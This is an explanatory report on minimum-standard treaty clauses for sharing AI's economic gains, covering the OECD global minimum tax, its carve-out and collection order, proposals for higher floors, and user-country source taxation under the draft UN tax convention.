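# Minimum-standard treaty clauses for sharing the gains from advanced AI across countries

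## Minimum standards in treaties and the gains from AI

A minimum-standard clause, or floor, is a treaty provision that sets a level every party must reach and may exceed, through laws it designs itself. Governments tend to use floors when they fear a race to the bottom, in which countries lower taxes or standards one after another to attract or keep business, but do not want a treaty to set all their tax or labour law. A prominent recent example is the 15% minimum tax on large multinationals' profits, agreed in 2021.

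The companies that build the most capable AI systems are based in a few host countries. Most other countries are user countries, whose people and firms buy AI services from companies based elsewhere. A minimum standard might stop host countries from undercutting each other's taxes on AI profits. It is harder to say whether it could also bring some of the gains to user countries.

### What makes a clause a floor

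A treaty that required every party to tax AI companies at exactly 15% would set a uniform rule, and a government that charged 20% would be in breach. The same government would comply if 15% were only a floor.

A ceiling sets a maximum. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes one for AI safety, under which parties would ban any system whose development takes more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps used to measure computing work. The same provision can be both a ceiling and a floor, depending on what the number is taken to limit. This cap limits what companies may build, but it also sets a minimum for how strict each government has to be, and Article XI of the draft leaves states free to regulate smaller systems as well.

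A duty of best efforts is weaker, because the party only has to try. Adding a number does not by itself make such a promise effective. The United Nations has a target for foreign aid of 0.7% of gross national income, but only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded it in 2023, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

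A floor clause can bind governments only if it specifies what they measure, the level they must reach, who checks, and what follows a breach. Suppose a treaty requires every party to ensure that large AI companies pay an effective tax rate (tax paid divided by profit) of at least 15% on the profit they earn in its territory. One country has a headline rate of 20% and a generous research deduction. A company that makes $100 million in profit there deducts $50 million and pays 20% of the remainder, which is $10 million. Its effective rate is therefore 10%, which is below the floor even though the headline rate is above it. If the treaty measured the headline rate instead, the country would comply without collecting any more tax.

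The country can make up the shortfall however it likes. It could shrink the deduction, raise the headline rate to 30%, or leave both alone and charge this company an extra $5 million. This freedom makes minimum standards easier to sign than uniform rules but harder to check, because an inspector has to work out the combined effect of a country's rules.

If only the country's own tax office checks compliance, its government can choose to be lenient. An outside body or the tax offices of the treaty's other parties would be stricter, but they would need the company's accounts. A breach might lead to a critical report, the loss of a trade advantage, or a right for other countries to collect the missing $5 million themselves, which is roughly the idea behind the 2021 minimum tax.

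### The gains and where they arise

"The gains from AI" may mean company profits, the tax revenue on those profits, the higher productivity of whoever uses the systems, or access to the systems. These gains arise in different places, so a clause that covers one may miss the others.

Profits are the most concentrated. Dennis and colleagues reported that the most advanced general-purpose AI companies were mainly in the United States and China in January 2025, with firms in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates trying to join them. They think it is plausible that, by default, most of the financial proceeds will go to people in the few countries that dominate the industry. Computing power is also concentrated. The United States and China control far more of it than any other country. In the chip supply chain, the Dutch firm ASML dominates the lithography machines that print advanced chips,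 and the American firm NVIDIA dominates chip design. The cost of developing advanced models helps explain this concentration. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 took an estimated $78 million of computing, Google spent $191 million on computing for Gemini Ultra, and both models are now old.

Sales are a poor guide to profit, though. Dennis and colleagues cite press reports from 2024 that some leading developers were running at a loss. A minimum tax rate on profit raises no revenue from a company that makes no profit, however many subscriptions it sells.

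Tax revenue depends on profit and on the rules for which country may tax it. A country whose citizens pay a monthly fee to a company with no office there may collect little or no tax on that company's profit.

Productivity gains, by contrast, arise where people use the systems. A hospital in Kenya that saves staff time with an American chatbot keeps the saving in Kenya without a treaty. By early 2025 ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were available in most countries, but availability helps people less if they cannot afford the service or get online. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month worldwide. Dennis and colleagues put the price of a year's subscription at a fifth or more of average annual income in low-income countries. About a third of the world's population has no reliable internet access. In Sub-Saharan Africa only 37% of people were online in 2023, against around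 90% in Europe and the Americas.

Productivity gains in one country may also come at another's expense. Many poorer countries compete on cheap labour, and some economists cited by Dennis and colleagues expect labour-saving AI to erode that advantage. Such a country might lose more from lower demand for its workers than it gains from buying AI. Nobody can yet say how common this will be, and forecasts of AI's effect on growth range from modest to enormous.

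### Resources, access and money

Benefit sharing is the usual name for deliberate efforts to give other countries part of AI's gains. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) distinguish it from the passive spread of AI through markets. They warn that both words are contested, because "sharing" can describe dependence on a supplier, and calling the gains "benefits" can hide what companies extracted from other countries to earn them.

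The GovAI report divides the options by the stage of production at which the sharing happens.

- **Resources** are what developers need to build and adapt AI: computing power, skilled people, data, and knowledge of training methods. Governments could pool computers, much as European states pooled money for particle physics at CERN, or pay for cloud computing on behalf of developers in poorer countries.
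- **Access** means use of finished systems, through applications, through the interfaces that let other software call a model, or through models that anyone may download. Subsidies and lower prices for poorer countries belong here.
- **Financial proceeds** are money. Companies could hand over part of their profits directly, as in the Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal under which AI companies commit in advance to donate a share of profits above some very high threshold. Or a public body could collect and distribute the money, through taxes and foreign aid, a multilateral fund, or dividends on shares that it holds in AI companies.

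The choice depends on what the recipient wants. Money is the most flexible, since a government can spend it on computing, subscriptions, or clean water. It helps less when a government wants its own AI industry but cannot buy the chips or keep the engineers. In 2022, reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there. A host country can grant access quickly and withdraw it just as quickly, and Dennis and colleagues point out that a country that has planned around shared benefits may end up more vulnerable than before if the host reneges. This risk is a decent argument for putting promises into a treaty. Sharing resources and access can also spread dangerous capabilities, a problem that cash raises less directly.

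### What a floor could fix

The simplest candidate for a minimum standard is a tax floor, under which every party taxes AI profits at or above an agreed rate so that companies cannot pressure governments to undercut one another below it. A floor only ensures that some government collects the tax. If the host country collects it, user countries receive none of the revenue unless another rule requires sharing it with them.

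A minimum standard could instead require each party, or each large company, to pay at least a given share of some base to other countries or to a common fund. This addresses the distribution of gains directly, which is also why it would require the most from host countries.

A third possibility is access on set terms. Host countries might guarantee that their companies will offer AI systems in every country in the treaty at prices tied to local incomes, or that they will reserve a minimum amount of computing time for researchers in low-income countries. Customers in rich countries could get around the price rules by using a virtual private network to pose as customers in poor ones. Security is a larger obstacle, because a host government is unlikely to guarantee foreign access to systems it regards as dangerous. A realistic minimum standard for access would therefore probably exclude the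 most capable models.

Finally, a minimum standard could protect workers who lose their jobs to AI, for example with six months of support at 60% of their old wage. Each country would pay for the jobs lost there. A user country with many exposed workers and no AI company to tax would bear the cost without any matching income, unless the clause also provided funding from elsewhere.

Philosophy offers some guidance on how high these levels should be, but no numbers. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, based on human rights, beneficence, the luck of birth, the shared history of knowledge, and injustice in the world economy. They concede that the human-rights argument no longer applies once people's basic needs are met. Someone persuaded by that argument alone would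 therefore set the floor by need. The argument from shared knowledge treats inventions as the product of a collective practice, so it might justify a share of the proceeds however rich the recipients already are. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh leave the institutional design to others.

### What existing texts provide

Very little of this has made it into treaty language. The article on benefits in Miotti's draft, Article VII, is one sentence long. Each party "undertakes to collaborate in good-faith" on effective measures so that the potential benefits of safe AI reach the whole world. The article specifies no amount, no one to check compliance, and no consequence for failing to comply. Miotti wrote firmer obligations for safety. The computing cap comes with a number, a yearly review in Geneva, and a duty on governments to report where their large concentrations of advanced chips are.

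Other safety proposals have much the same emphasis. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed those published since 2023. They left out labour markets and global inequality on the ground that the proposals do not directly apply to these issues. They do describe two proposals that allow for benefit sharing, both for a framework convention, a broad treaty whose parties settle the details later in separate protocols. One includes benefit sharing partly to give countries an economic reason to join.

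The closest thing to a real AI treaty is a framework convention on AI and its effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe (2024), a European human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. Formally, the convention sets a minimum standard. Article 1 requires each party to give effect to it through "appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures", and Article 22 allows parties to grant wider protection than the text requires. Parties have already used this latitude. The European Union declared that it would apply the convention's principles to private companies through its own AI Act, while Ukraine chose to take "other appropriate measures".

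The convention is weak when measured against the four parts of a floor clause. Its standards cover matters such as privacy, transparency and remedies, but most set no fixed level. Each party sets up its own independent oversight body and reports to a conference of the parties within two years of joining. If two parties disagree over what the text requires, Article 29 directs them to negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

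The Council of Europe text contains almost nothing on the gains from AI, and it mentions employment and labour only in the preamble. Article 10 comes closest. It commits parties to measures against inequality that aim at "fair, just and equitable outcomes", but ties these to each party's existing human-rights obligations. No article requires a party to share money, computing power or access with another country. The preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, so a protocol on gains is at least legally conceivable.

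The convention also does not bind anyone yet, because it needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. In June 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May. The United States has signed but not ratified. China has not signed, and no African country is on the list.

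### Where the disagreement lies

People disagree about what, if anything, should fill this gap. Some favour a common tax floor, so that AI profits cannot escape to wherever the rate is lowest. Others would let user countries tax AI services at the point of sale, without waiting for host countries to pass anything on. A third group wants a global fund or dividend with compulsory contributions. A fourth wants no treaty on gains, arguing that markets may spread the benefits anyway, that host countries would never accept real obligations, or that sharing could spread dangerous systems along with useful ones. Much of the disagreement is about factual questions that older treaties can help answer: whether the global minimum tax has stopped countries undercutting each other, whether governments keep labour standards that carry no penalty, and whether the threat of trade penalties changes their behaviour.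 People also disagree about whether anyone can bind the United States and China, whether money raised under a treaty reaches the countries it was meant for, and whether negotiators can define a gain from AI precisely enough to set a minimum standard for sharing it.

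## The case for a common tax floor

Governments in developed countries raise nearly half of their revenue from taxes on wages and only about 12% from taxes on company profits. The case for a floor under AI taxation usually starts from that imbalance, since AI that replaces workers would move income from heavily taxed wages to lightly taxed profits. The Windfall Trust, a group that works on AI's economic effects, makes this argument at length in its essay *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* and proposes a higher floor for the world's most profitable companies.

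Suppose a firm spends $100,000 a year to employ someone. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, income tax and social contributions take an average of 34.9% of that cost, or $34,900. If an AI system does the work instead and the whole $100,000 becomes profit, the average corporate tax rate of 20.2% yields $20,200, or less once the owner deducts the cost of chips and electricity. This comparison is rough because shareholders may also pay tax on dividends, and much of the saving may go to customers if competition lowers prices. The Windfall Trust also acknowledges that very fast growth could make up for the lost revenue.

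Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, likewise expect that the main burden of taxation will have to shift away from labour. The Windfall Trust credits them with the idea of taxing consumption more, while Clausing (2026), in *The future of US international corporate tax reform*, gives reasons for taxing profits instead. The richest 1% of Americans receive 52% of capital income but only 12% of labour income. More than 70% of the income from American shares goes to pension funds, endowments, foreigners and others whom the United States does not tax as individuals, so a tax on the company is the only way to reach it. And a tax on excess profit (profit beyond the normal return on investment) gives a company little reason to hire or invest less.

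The Windfall Trust is also concerned that if AI leaves each industry with a handful of dominant companies based in a few countries, other governments could lose both the wages they used to tax and the local firms that used to pay tax on profits. Google, for example, pays over 80% of its corporate tax in the United States but earns less than half of its revenue there.

Few governments raise their corporate tax on their own. Clausing's explanation is that multinationals can move their profits, so each government fears losing that income and ends up taxing workers instead. She calls this a collective action problem and proposes "implementing minimum standards, and working to strengthen them in the years ahead."

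### How countries undercut each other

Suppose companies can report a total profit of 100 in either country A or country B. They report half in each if the tax rates are equal, and all of it in the country with the lower rate if they differ.

| Tax rates | Where the profit goes | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Both 20% | 50 to each | 10 each |
| A 15%, B 20% | All to A | A 15, B 0 |
| Both 15% | 50 to each | 7.5 each |
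| A 15%, B 10% | All to B | A 0, B 10 |
| Both 10% | 50 to each | 5 each |

Each government is right to cut its rate, given what the other charges. While B charges 20%, A collects 15 instead of 10 by cutting to 15%. Once A has cut, B collects 7.5 instead of nothing by following. Yet after two rounds of cuts, each government collects half of what it did at the start, and the companies keep the difference. Devereux (2022), in *International Tax Competition and Coordination with a Global Minimum Tax*, likens this kind of competition to the prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leaves both worse off than cooperation would.

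Devereux also explains why the pressure falls on profit taxes. Governments feel very little need to match a neighbour's lower value-added tax, because businesses pay it where the customer is, and customers stay put. To escape a profit tax, however, a company can move its factory or just its profit. For instance, a subsidiary in a low-tax country can own the patents and charge the rest of the group for using them. Each dollar of profit moved from a country with a 20% rate to one with no tax saves 20 cents.

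The Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, disputes that this is a race to the bottom. According to its *Global tax competition*, countries have cut their rates, attracted investment and collected more corporate tax all at once. The two-country example rules this out by fixing total profit at 100. If lower taxes cause companies to invest more, total profit grows and revenue can hold up. But revenue would also rise if profits grew for unrelated reasons, and higher rates would then have raised even more. Revenue totals alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. The investment argument is also weak for profits that move only on paper, because they bring no new investment.

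A treaty could instead set a floor of 15% and let either country collect the difference if the other taxes below it. If both countries tax at 15% and B cuts its rate to 10%, companies gain nothing by moving because they would still pay 15% in total, so the profit stays evenly split. B's revenue would fall from 7.5 to 5 and A could collect the missing 2.5, so B has no reason to make the cut.

The floor does not prevent the earlier cut from 20% to 15%, though, which still benefits whichever country makes it first. Keeping both countries at 20% would require a floor of 20%.

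### How the global minimum tax works

The global minimum tax applies this idea to real companies. The OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2021) contains its model rules, which governments copy into their own law. The tax is looser than a minimum-standard treaty clause. Hebous and Keen (2021) point out in *Pareto-Improving Minimum Corporate Taxation* that a government that approved the 2021 agreement only has to accept that others may impose the minimum, even on profits earned in its own territory, and does not have to impose it itself.

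The rules apply to groups that operate in more than one country and had revenue of at least €750 million in two or more of the previous four years. Haufler and Kato (2024), in *A Global Minimum Tax for Large Firms Only*, estimate that this covers about 30% of multinationals and roughly 90% of multinational profits. A group can ignore any country where its average revenue is below €10 million and its average profit is below €1 million.

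The group calculates its effective tax rate separately for each country, starting from the profits in its financial accounts rather than its tax return. If the rate were a worldwide average, a group could easily avoid the minimum by offsetting low-taxed profits with high-taxed ones. For example, a group with a profit of 50 taxed at 25% in one country and another 50 taxed at 5% in a second has an average rate of 15%, so it would owe nothing more. When the rate is calculated by country, the group is ten percentage points below the 15% minimum in the second country.

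Before applying the shortfall, the group subtracts an allowance for real activity in that country, called the **substance carve-out**. It is based on what the group pays its staff there and the book value of its buildings, machines and other physical assets there. The allowance will eventually be 5% of each, but it started higher to ease the transition. For financial years that begin in 2026, it is 9.4% of payroll and 7.4% of assets. Profit above the allowance is called excess profit.

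**The top-up tax.** The group multiplies the excess profit by the gap between 15% and its effective rate in the country.

A hypothetical AI group earns a profit of 100 in a low-tax country and pays 5 in tax there. Its local payroll is 10, and it has servers worth 200 in a local data centre. The same calculation without the servers appears alongside.

| | With servers | Without servers |
|---|---|---|
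| Profit | 100 | 100 |
| Tax already paid | 5 | 5 |
| Payroll allowance (9.4% of 10) | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Asset allowance (7.4% of 200) | 14.80 | 0 |
| Excess profit | 84.26 | 99.06 |
| Top-up tax (10% of excess profit) | 8.43 | 9.91 |
| Total tax | 13.43 | 14.91 |

The group with the data centre pays 13.4%, although the advertised minimum is 15%. It would pay 12.6% if the country charged no corporate tax. *The Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Tax Competition*, an article in the *World Tax Journal*, therefore describes the floor as 15% of excess profit.

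Heavy spending on data centres lowers the effective floor further. In the example, servers worth 1,000 would reduce the total tax to 7.5, and servers worth about 1,340 would eliminate the top-up. An AI company that builds well ahead of its profits could plausibly have assets on that scale. The allowance does not depend on what earned the profit, so a group that books worldwide licence fees for its models in a low-tax country can shelter part of them by putting a data centre there. Software and model weights earn no allowance because they are not physical assets.

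The effect is limited. Servers lose book value quickly, so the allowance shrinks too. By 2033, when the carve-out rates fall to 5%, the group in the example would pay just under 14. In 2026 its servers save it 1.48 in tax, or 0.74% of their book value, and that saving alone will probably not decide where a data centre goes. People who mainly want to tax excess profit may also find the carve-out reasonable, since it roughly exempts a normal return on the investment. It becomes a problem for them when the allowance exceeds that return or shelters profits that have little to do with the servers.

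Governments can also compete below the floor more directly by giving money back to companies. The rules count certain refundable tax credits as income to the company rather than as a cut in its tax. Suppose a company with a profit of 100 and no carve-out pays 15 in tax, then receives a credit of 5 from its government. If the credit counted as a tax cut, the effective rate would be 10% and the top-up would take back all 5. Because the credit counts as income, the company has paid 15 on a profit of 105, so it owes a top-up of only 0.75 and keeps 4.25 of the credit. *The Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Tax Competition* identifies grants and these credits as the ways to compete below the floor.

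### Who collects, and why staying out is costly

The 8.43 of top-up tax in the example has to go to some government, and the rules set an order.

1. The low-tax country itself can collect it through a domestic top-up tax. The OECD's *Pillar Two model rules in a nutshell* explains that the group can credit this in full against anything it would owe elsewhere, so the country keeps the first right to tax profits in its own territory.
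2. If the low-tax country does not collect, the parent-country rule lets the government of the group's headquarters do so. If that government has not adopted the rule either, the right passes to the country of a holding company further down the chain of ownership, where there is one.
3. If tax is still left over, the backstop rule lets other countries where the group operates collect it, mainly by refusing the group's local companies some of their usual deductions.

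Countries that apply the backstop rule divide the money by a formula that weights the group's employees and physical assets equally. A country with 30% of the employees and 10% of the assets in those countries would get 20%, or 1.69 of the 8.43. A country where the group has only customers would get nothing.

The parent-country rule covers profits in foreign subsidiaries but not lightly taxed profits in the headquarters country. If an AI company books its profits at home, only a domestic top-up tax or the backstop can tax them. But the backstop exempts young multinationals for up to five years, as long as they operate in no more than six countries and hold no more than €50 million of physical assets outside their main country.

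The order of collection makes the floor partly self-enforcing. Suppose the low-tax country in the example refuses to take part. It collects 5, the headquarters country collects 8.43, and the group pays 13.43 in total. If the low-tax country adopts a domestic top-up tax instead, the group still pays 13.43, but that country keeps all of it. Refusing no longer attracts companies, because they save nothing, and it gives revenue to another government. The country therefore has a reason to comply without a court or inspector ordering it to.

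Devereux concludes that the agreement needed its 140 or so members only for political acceptability. Once the large countries where multinationals are headquartered adopt the rules, other countries have a reason to follow. He thinks an agreement among OECD members, or even just the G7, would probably have had a similar result. The domestic top-up tax was a major concession to low-tax countries. It appeared in the model rules of December 2021, after governments had signed the agreement in October, so it is unclear what they thought they were agreeing to.

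The weak point is that headquarters countries may prefer to let their own multinationals save tax abroad. The backstop gives them a reason not to, since other governments will otherwise collect the tax. But Devereux points out that if the system succeeds and every low-tax country collects its own top-up, the parent-country and backstop rules raise very little. Governments still have to maintain these complicated laws, purely because everyone else's behaviour depends on them.

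Koch, Ostermann and Spengel (2026), in *Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Domestic Tax Legislation*, note that a low-tax country may also do best without a domestic top-up tax when no other country can collect the top-up, and that it becomes even more attractive if its rivals raise their rates. In the example, the group would pay 5 there instead of 13.43. The side-by-side arrangement of January 2026 made it more likely that no other country can collect, because it exempts groups based in the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are, from both the parent-country and the backstop rules.

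### Would higher-tax countries drift down to the floor?

In the two-country example, a 15% floor keeps both countries from cutting their rates below 15%, but they can still cut them to 15%. Critics of floors expect this to happen in practice, with governments that now charge 20% or 25% treating 15% as the normal rate. Koch and colleagues think the risk is greatest for countries only slightly above the floor. Such a country can cut its ordinary rate towards 15% to stay competitive without giving up much revenue, and if large companies end up paying less than 15%, its domestic top-up tax recovers most of the difference. A country that depends on a much higher rate has less to gain from cutting it.

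The main theoretical reply is that the example exaggerates how easily profit moves. Real companies shift only some of it, because shifting costs money and gets harder the more they do. A high-tax government weighs the extra revenue from a higher rate against the profit it drives away. When a floor forces the low-tax country to raise its rate, less profit leaves the high-tax country at any given rate, so the high-tax country can raise its own rate too.

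Hebous and Keen built this into a model of two countries, in which each government chooses the best rate it can, given the other's. The size of the high-tax country's response depends on two numbers. One is the value its government puts on a dollar of tax revenue compared with a dollar of private income, written Λ. The other is the weight it gives to what its companies gain by shifting profit, written α, which runs from 0 (no weight) to 0.5 (full weight). For each percentage point that the low-tax country's rate goes up, the high-tax country raises its own by

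(Λ − 2α) / 2(Λ − α).

With Λ at 1.5 and α at 0.5, this comes to a quarter of a point. In one calibration with these values, the low-tax country starts at 12.5%, which was Ireland's rate, and the high-tax country starts at 19.5%. A floor of 15% raises the high-tax country's preferred rate to about 20.2%, which is further from the floor.

The low-tax country can gain as well. It loses some of the profit shifted into it, but it taxes what remains at a higher rate, and the high-tax country's own rate increase slows the loss. With these values, a country that starts at 12.5% gains most from a floor of 14.6% and still gains from any floor up to 16.7%. If the high-tax government gives the gains from profit shifting only half weight, the upper limit rises to 20.8%. This is a strong argument for a floor, because countries can agree much more easily on a treaty that benefits both.

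A tax floor does not benefit every tax haven. In the model, if the floor stays below the other country's rate, a low-tax country can gain only if the floor is no more than double its starting rate. A country that used to charge 5% would therefore lose from a 15% floor. Haufler and Kato's simulations are less favorable to havens in general. A 15% minimum raises worldwide tax revenue by $149 billion to $156 billion but reduces the havens' own revenue.

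The reply also depends on high-tax governments responding as the model assumes. Hebous and Keen cite estimates from advanced economies that when the average foreign rate falls by one point, a government cuts its own by 0.34 to 0.67 points. A study that included developing countries found a smaller response of 0.25 to 0.3 points. These estimates support the idea that rates move together, but they come from a long period in which rates were mostly falling. It is less certain that governments will match each other's increases as readily.

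In theory, the critics' prediction comes true in one setting, where the high-tax government sets its rate first. It knows the floor prevents the low-tax country from cutting its rate in response, so it can lower its own and win back some profit, leaving the low-tax country worse off. Something similar has happened among German towns. When a legal minimum business tax forced some towns to raise their rates, high-tax neighbours lowered theirs. Hebous and Keen think towns are a poor guide to countries, partly because the residents of a town seldom own the companies it taxes. They may be right, but in the towns' case a real minimum did pull higher rates down.

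Because of the carve-out, the floor is weaker for investment in factories and data centres than for profit that moves only on paper. Koch and colleagues cite an article by the economists Eckhard Janeba and Guttorm Schjelderup on this point. A low-tax country can keep its ordinary rate low to attract real activity and still collect top-up tax on the excess profit. Devereux nonetheless expects the agreement to put a significant floor under tax competition. Both can be true because governments would find it much harder to compete for profits with no real activity behind them, but would still compete for servers and staff.

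Countries also still compete to tax companies too small to be covered by the minimum. Haufler and Kato find that once the minimum is around 15% or 16%, havens do best with two rates, the minimum for large groups and a lower one for the rest. Ireland did roughly this when it kept its 12.5% rate and added a top-up to 15% for large multinationals. If the minimum rises high enough, the high-tax country in their model also offers small firms a lower rate. This matters less for AI than it might elsewhere, because the companies expected to earn most of the profit have revenue well above €750 million.

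A low floor can even do harm. Johannesen, an economist at the University of Copenhagen, shows that if havens charge more but companies continue to shift profit into them, money passes from the companies' home countries to the havens' governments. The home countries are certain to gain overall only if the minimum is high enough to end profit shifting altogether. By that reasoning, a 15% floor may be too low.

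### A higher floor for the most profitable companies

The Windfall Trust wants to continue with the OECD project, which it calls "the most thoughtful and feasible solution for fair global corporate taxation governance today," and to raise the project's numbers step by step.

The minimum rate would rise from 15% to perhaps 25% for the largest and most profitable multinationals. The average corporate tax rate in the OECD is 20.2%, so these companies would, by design, pay a higher rate than ordinary firms do in many countries. The global rules would set the minimum only for this top tier, and each government would decide how to tax all other companies, which are the vast majority. The essay does not specify the profit level at which the higher rate should begin. As an illustration, it suggests that OpenAI might pay over 30% if it earned $100 billion, while a family business paid 20%.

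The proposal also takes up Pillar One, a companion plan from 2021 that has stalled. Under that plan, countries where a large multinational has its customers could tax a quarter of its residual profit, meaning profit above 10% of revenue. The Windfall Trust would raise the share to 30%, 40% or 50%. For example, an AI company with revenue of 1,000 and profit of 300 has a residual profit of 200. A country with a tenth of its sales could tax 5 of that profit under the original plan and 10 if the share were 50%. This half of the proposal changes which country may tax a profit, not how much tax the company must pay, so it is not a floor. The proposal includes it because a higher minimum rate alone would not move revenue to user countries.

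For the group in the earlier example, a 25% minimum would raise the total tax from 13.43 to 21.85 with the servers, and from 14.91 to 24.81 without them. The advantage of having a data centre in the country would double, from about 1.5 to about 3. Because a higher floor makes the carve-out more valuable, anyone who wants a higher floor should probably also want a smaller carve-out.

The revenue could be large. The Windfall Trust cites an OECD estimate that the 15% minimum would raise an extra $155 billion to $190 billion a year, close to Haufler and Kato's figure. Its own "ballpark" for a 25% minimum is at least $400 billion. To support this, it cites an EU Tax Observatory estimate that the European Union could raise nearly €170 billion a year from a 21% minimum, against about €80 billion at 15%. These sums cover all large multinationals, not just AI companies, and a minimum that exempts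 American groups would raise less.

A 25% floor would also go beyond what the theory supports. The gains that Hebous and Keen found for low-tax countries depend on a floor that leaves higher-tax countries free to set their own rates. If the floor exceeds those rates too, every country charges the same rate. Hebous and Keen treat this as full harmonisation, which in 2021 they considered not to be on any political agenda. So a low-tax country that can be persuaded to accept 15% or 17% out of self-interest may need another reason to accept 25%.

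Companies might split up to stay out of the top bracket, as the Windfall Trust admits. Creating more subsidiaries wouldn't help them, because the existing rules count the revenue of every company under common control. Breaking a group into separately owned businesses would work if the higher rate depended on the size of the profit, but that is a costly way to save tax. The Trust also acknowledges the older complaint that corporate tax hits the same income twice, once as profit and again as dividends, but argues that this matters less if an increasing share of economic growth goes to the owners of AI.

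Clausing proposes a similar plan for the United States alone. It would raise the corporate tax rate from 21% to 27% for companies with income above $5 million, and to 29.7% above $50 million. Fewer than 0.5% of profitable corporations would pay the top rate, but they account for about 89% of the tax base. American multinationals would also pay a minimum of roughly 23% or 25% on their foreign profits, country by country, and the United States would adopt the backstop rule. She estimates that the package would raise about $4 trillion over ten years. Afterwards the United States would negotiate with other governments to strengthen the global minimum. If the United States, as the largest host country, adopted a minimum of about 25%, the Windfall Trust's number would look much more achievable.

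The Windfall Trust acknowledges that governments are not about to agree to any of this. It expects "deep skepticism" from tax experts and calls its plan a long-term strategy. It hopes a crisis will change what governments consider possible, as the Second World War did for the monetary system and COVID-19 did for direct payments to citizens. The history of minimum taxes is only partly encouraging. Hebous and Keen recall that expert committees and the European Commission proposed minimum corporate rates for Europe of 50% in 1962, 45% in 1975 and 30% in 1992, and that governments adopted none of them. Governments later agreed on a worldwide minimum of 15%, half the lowest of those rates.

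Timing is a particular problem for AI because many AI companies have yet to make a taxable profit, as an opinion article in the Indian newspaper DT Next points out. Their early losses may delay the revenue further, because the model rules let a group carry tax credits for past losses into its first profitable years.

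## The case for letting user countries tax AI services

A country where an AI group has only customers collects none of the top-up tax, however high the minimum rate is. The African Group (54 states that negotiate together at the United Nations), India, and campaigners such as the Tax Justice Network therefore want a switch to source taxation. Under this approach, the country of the customer or payer taxes the income, even if the seller has no office there.

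When a bank in a user country replaces part of its call centre with a foreign company's AI system, it deducts the fees from its taxable profit, as it deducted the wages. But the staff paid income tax in that country, and the AI company may owe no tax there.

Many user countries have little revenue to spare. The UN's Economic Commission for Africa found that 20 of the 38 African economies it examined collected less tax in 2023 than 15% of GDP, a common benchmark for financing basic state functions. Across all industries, taxing multinationals where their real activity takes place could raise an extra $500 billion a year without higher tax rates, according to a study publicised in the Tax Justice Network's running account of the talks, *UN tax convention* (2026). AI services would account for only part of that.

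### Why tax treaties look for an office

The main legal obstacle is a rule almost a century old. The League of Nations produced the first model tax treaties in 1928 to stop two countries from taxing the same income, as Bajpai recounts in *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (2026). Under most treaties since then, a country may tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a permanent establishment there, meaning an office or other fixed place of business. The rule was reasonable when a company could hardly sell much abroad without one, and it gave tax officials somewhere to find the company's staff and books. The UN model treaty also counts a company as present if its staff provide services in the country for six months. But a company can sell access to a chatbot in a country without having an office or sending staff there. In a commentary on digital services, the UN (2020)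 accepted that a company can now be "substantially involved in another State's economy" without a fixed base in it.

The law firm Eversheds Sutherland explains in *First to finish* that a new digital tax in domestic law would generally not override an existing treaty until the two countries renegotiate it. Where there is no treaty, the new tax applies immediately.

That exception matters more than the debate suggests. According to Heitmüller's *The UN tax convention draft protocol on cross-border services* (International Centre for Tax and Development, 2026), existing treaties cover 81% of services imports worldwide and 76% to 78% for middle-income countries, but only 11% for low-income countries. So the poorest countries probably import most of their AI services from places with which they have no treaty, and they are already free to tax those imports. However, the provider's home country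 will not take that tax into account when it taxes the same income. Middle-income countries are the ones that need the treaties to change.

### The first attempt: Amount A

*Towards a UN Protocol for Taxing Cross-Border Services in a Digitalized Economy* (2024), a paper from the developing countries' think tank South Centre, lists Amount A among the notable earlier efforts. Amount A was the part of the OECD's Pillar One that would have let customers' countries tax a share of residual profit. It covered only groups with revenue above €20 billion and a profit margin above 10%, so it would have excluded a fast-growing AI company with thin profits. In exchange, governments would have withdrawn their digital services taxes, which many had introduced while they waited for it.

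Amount A stalled because it needed the consent of the United States, the country with the most to lose. The treaty text, which the OECD published in October 2023, required at least 30 ratifications to take effect, including from the home countries of at least 60% of the companies it covered. Too many of those companies were American to reach 60% without US ratification, which takes two-thirds of the Senate. India, Brazil and Colombia also objected to parts of the text, and governments missed their June 2024 target for signing it. The minimum tax survived longer because each government could adopt it in domestic law and collect it from foreign groups without waiting for their home countries to ratify a treaty.

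### What the UN draft asks of governments

Developing countries then put their effort into the UN convention, which consists of a framework treaty and two early protocols. Governments are discussing it in Nairobi from 30 November to 10 December 2026 and plan three more sessions before submitting it to the General Assembly in September 2027.

Article 5 of the framework, on the fair allocation of taxing rights, has become weaker during drafting. Under the UN's *Co-Lead's Draft Framework Convention Template* (2026), published in January, the parties would have agreed that countries with markets, revenues or economic activity "have a right to tax" a portion of the income. The Tax Justice Network's *Report of the Fifth Session of negotiations* (2026) reproduces the wording as of July, under which a fair allocation "shall reflect the real economic contribution" of each country, including those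 with markets, users or data, with or without physical presence. The parties would only have to "explore and pursue cooperative approaches" to achieve that allocation. The drafters had also deleted a duty to renegotiate treaties that conflict with the article.

Zambia, speaking for the African Group in August, concluded that Article 5 no longer contained a commitment. This seems right, because the July text has no amount, no test for when a country has received its fair share, and no consequence if it has not. The list of factors is also ambiguous. India pointed out that because the drafters joined the factors with "and", a country might have to satisfy all of them before it could tax anything, and proposed "or" instead. Several other governments feared that any one factor would be enough, so five countries could tax the same income.

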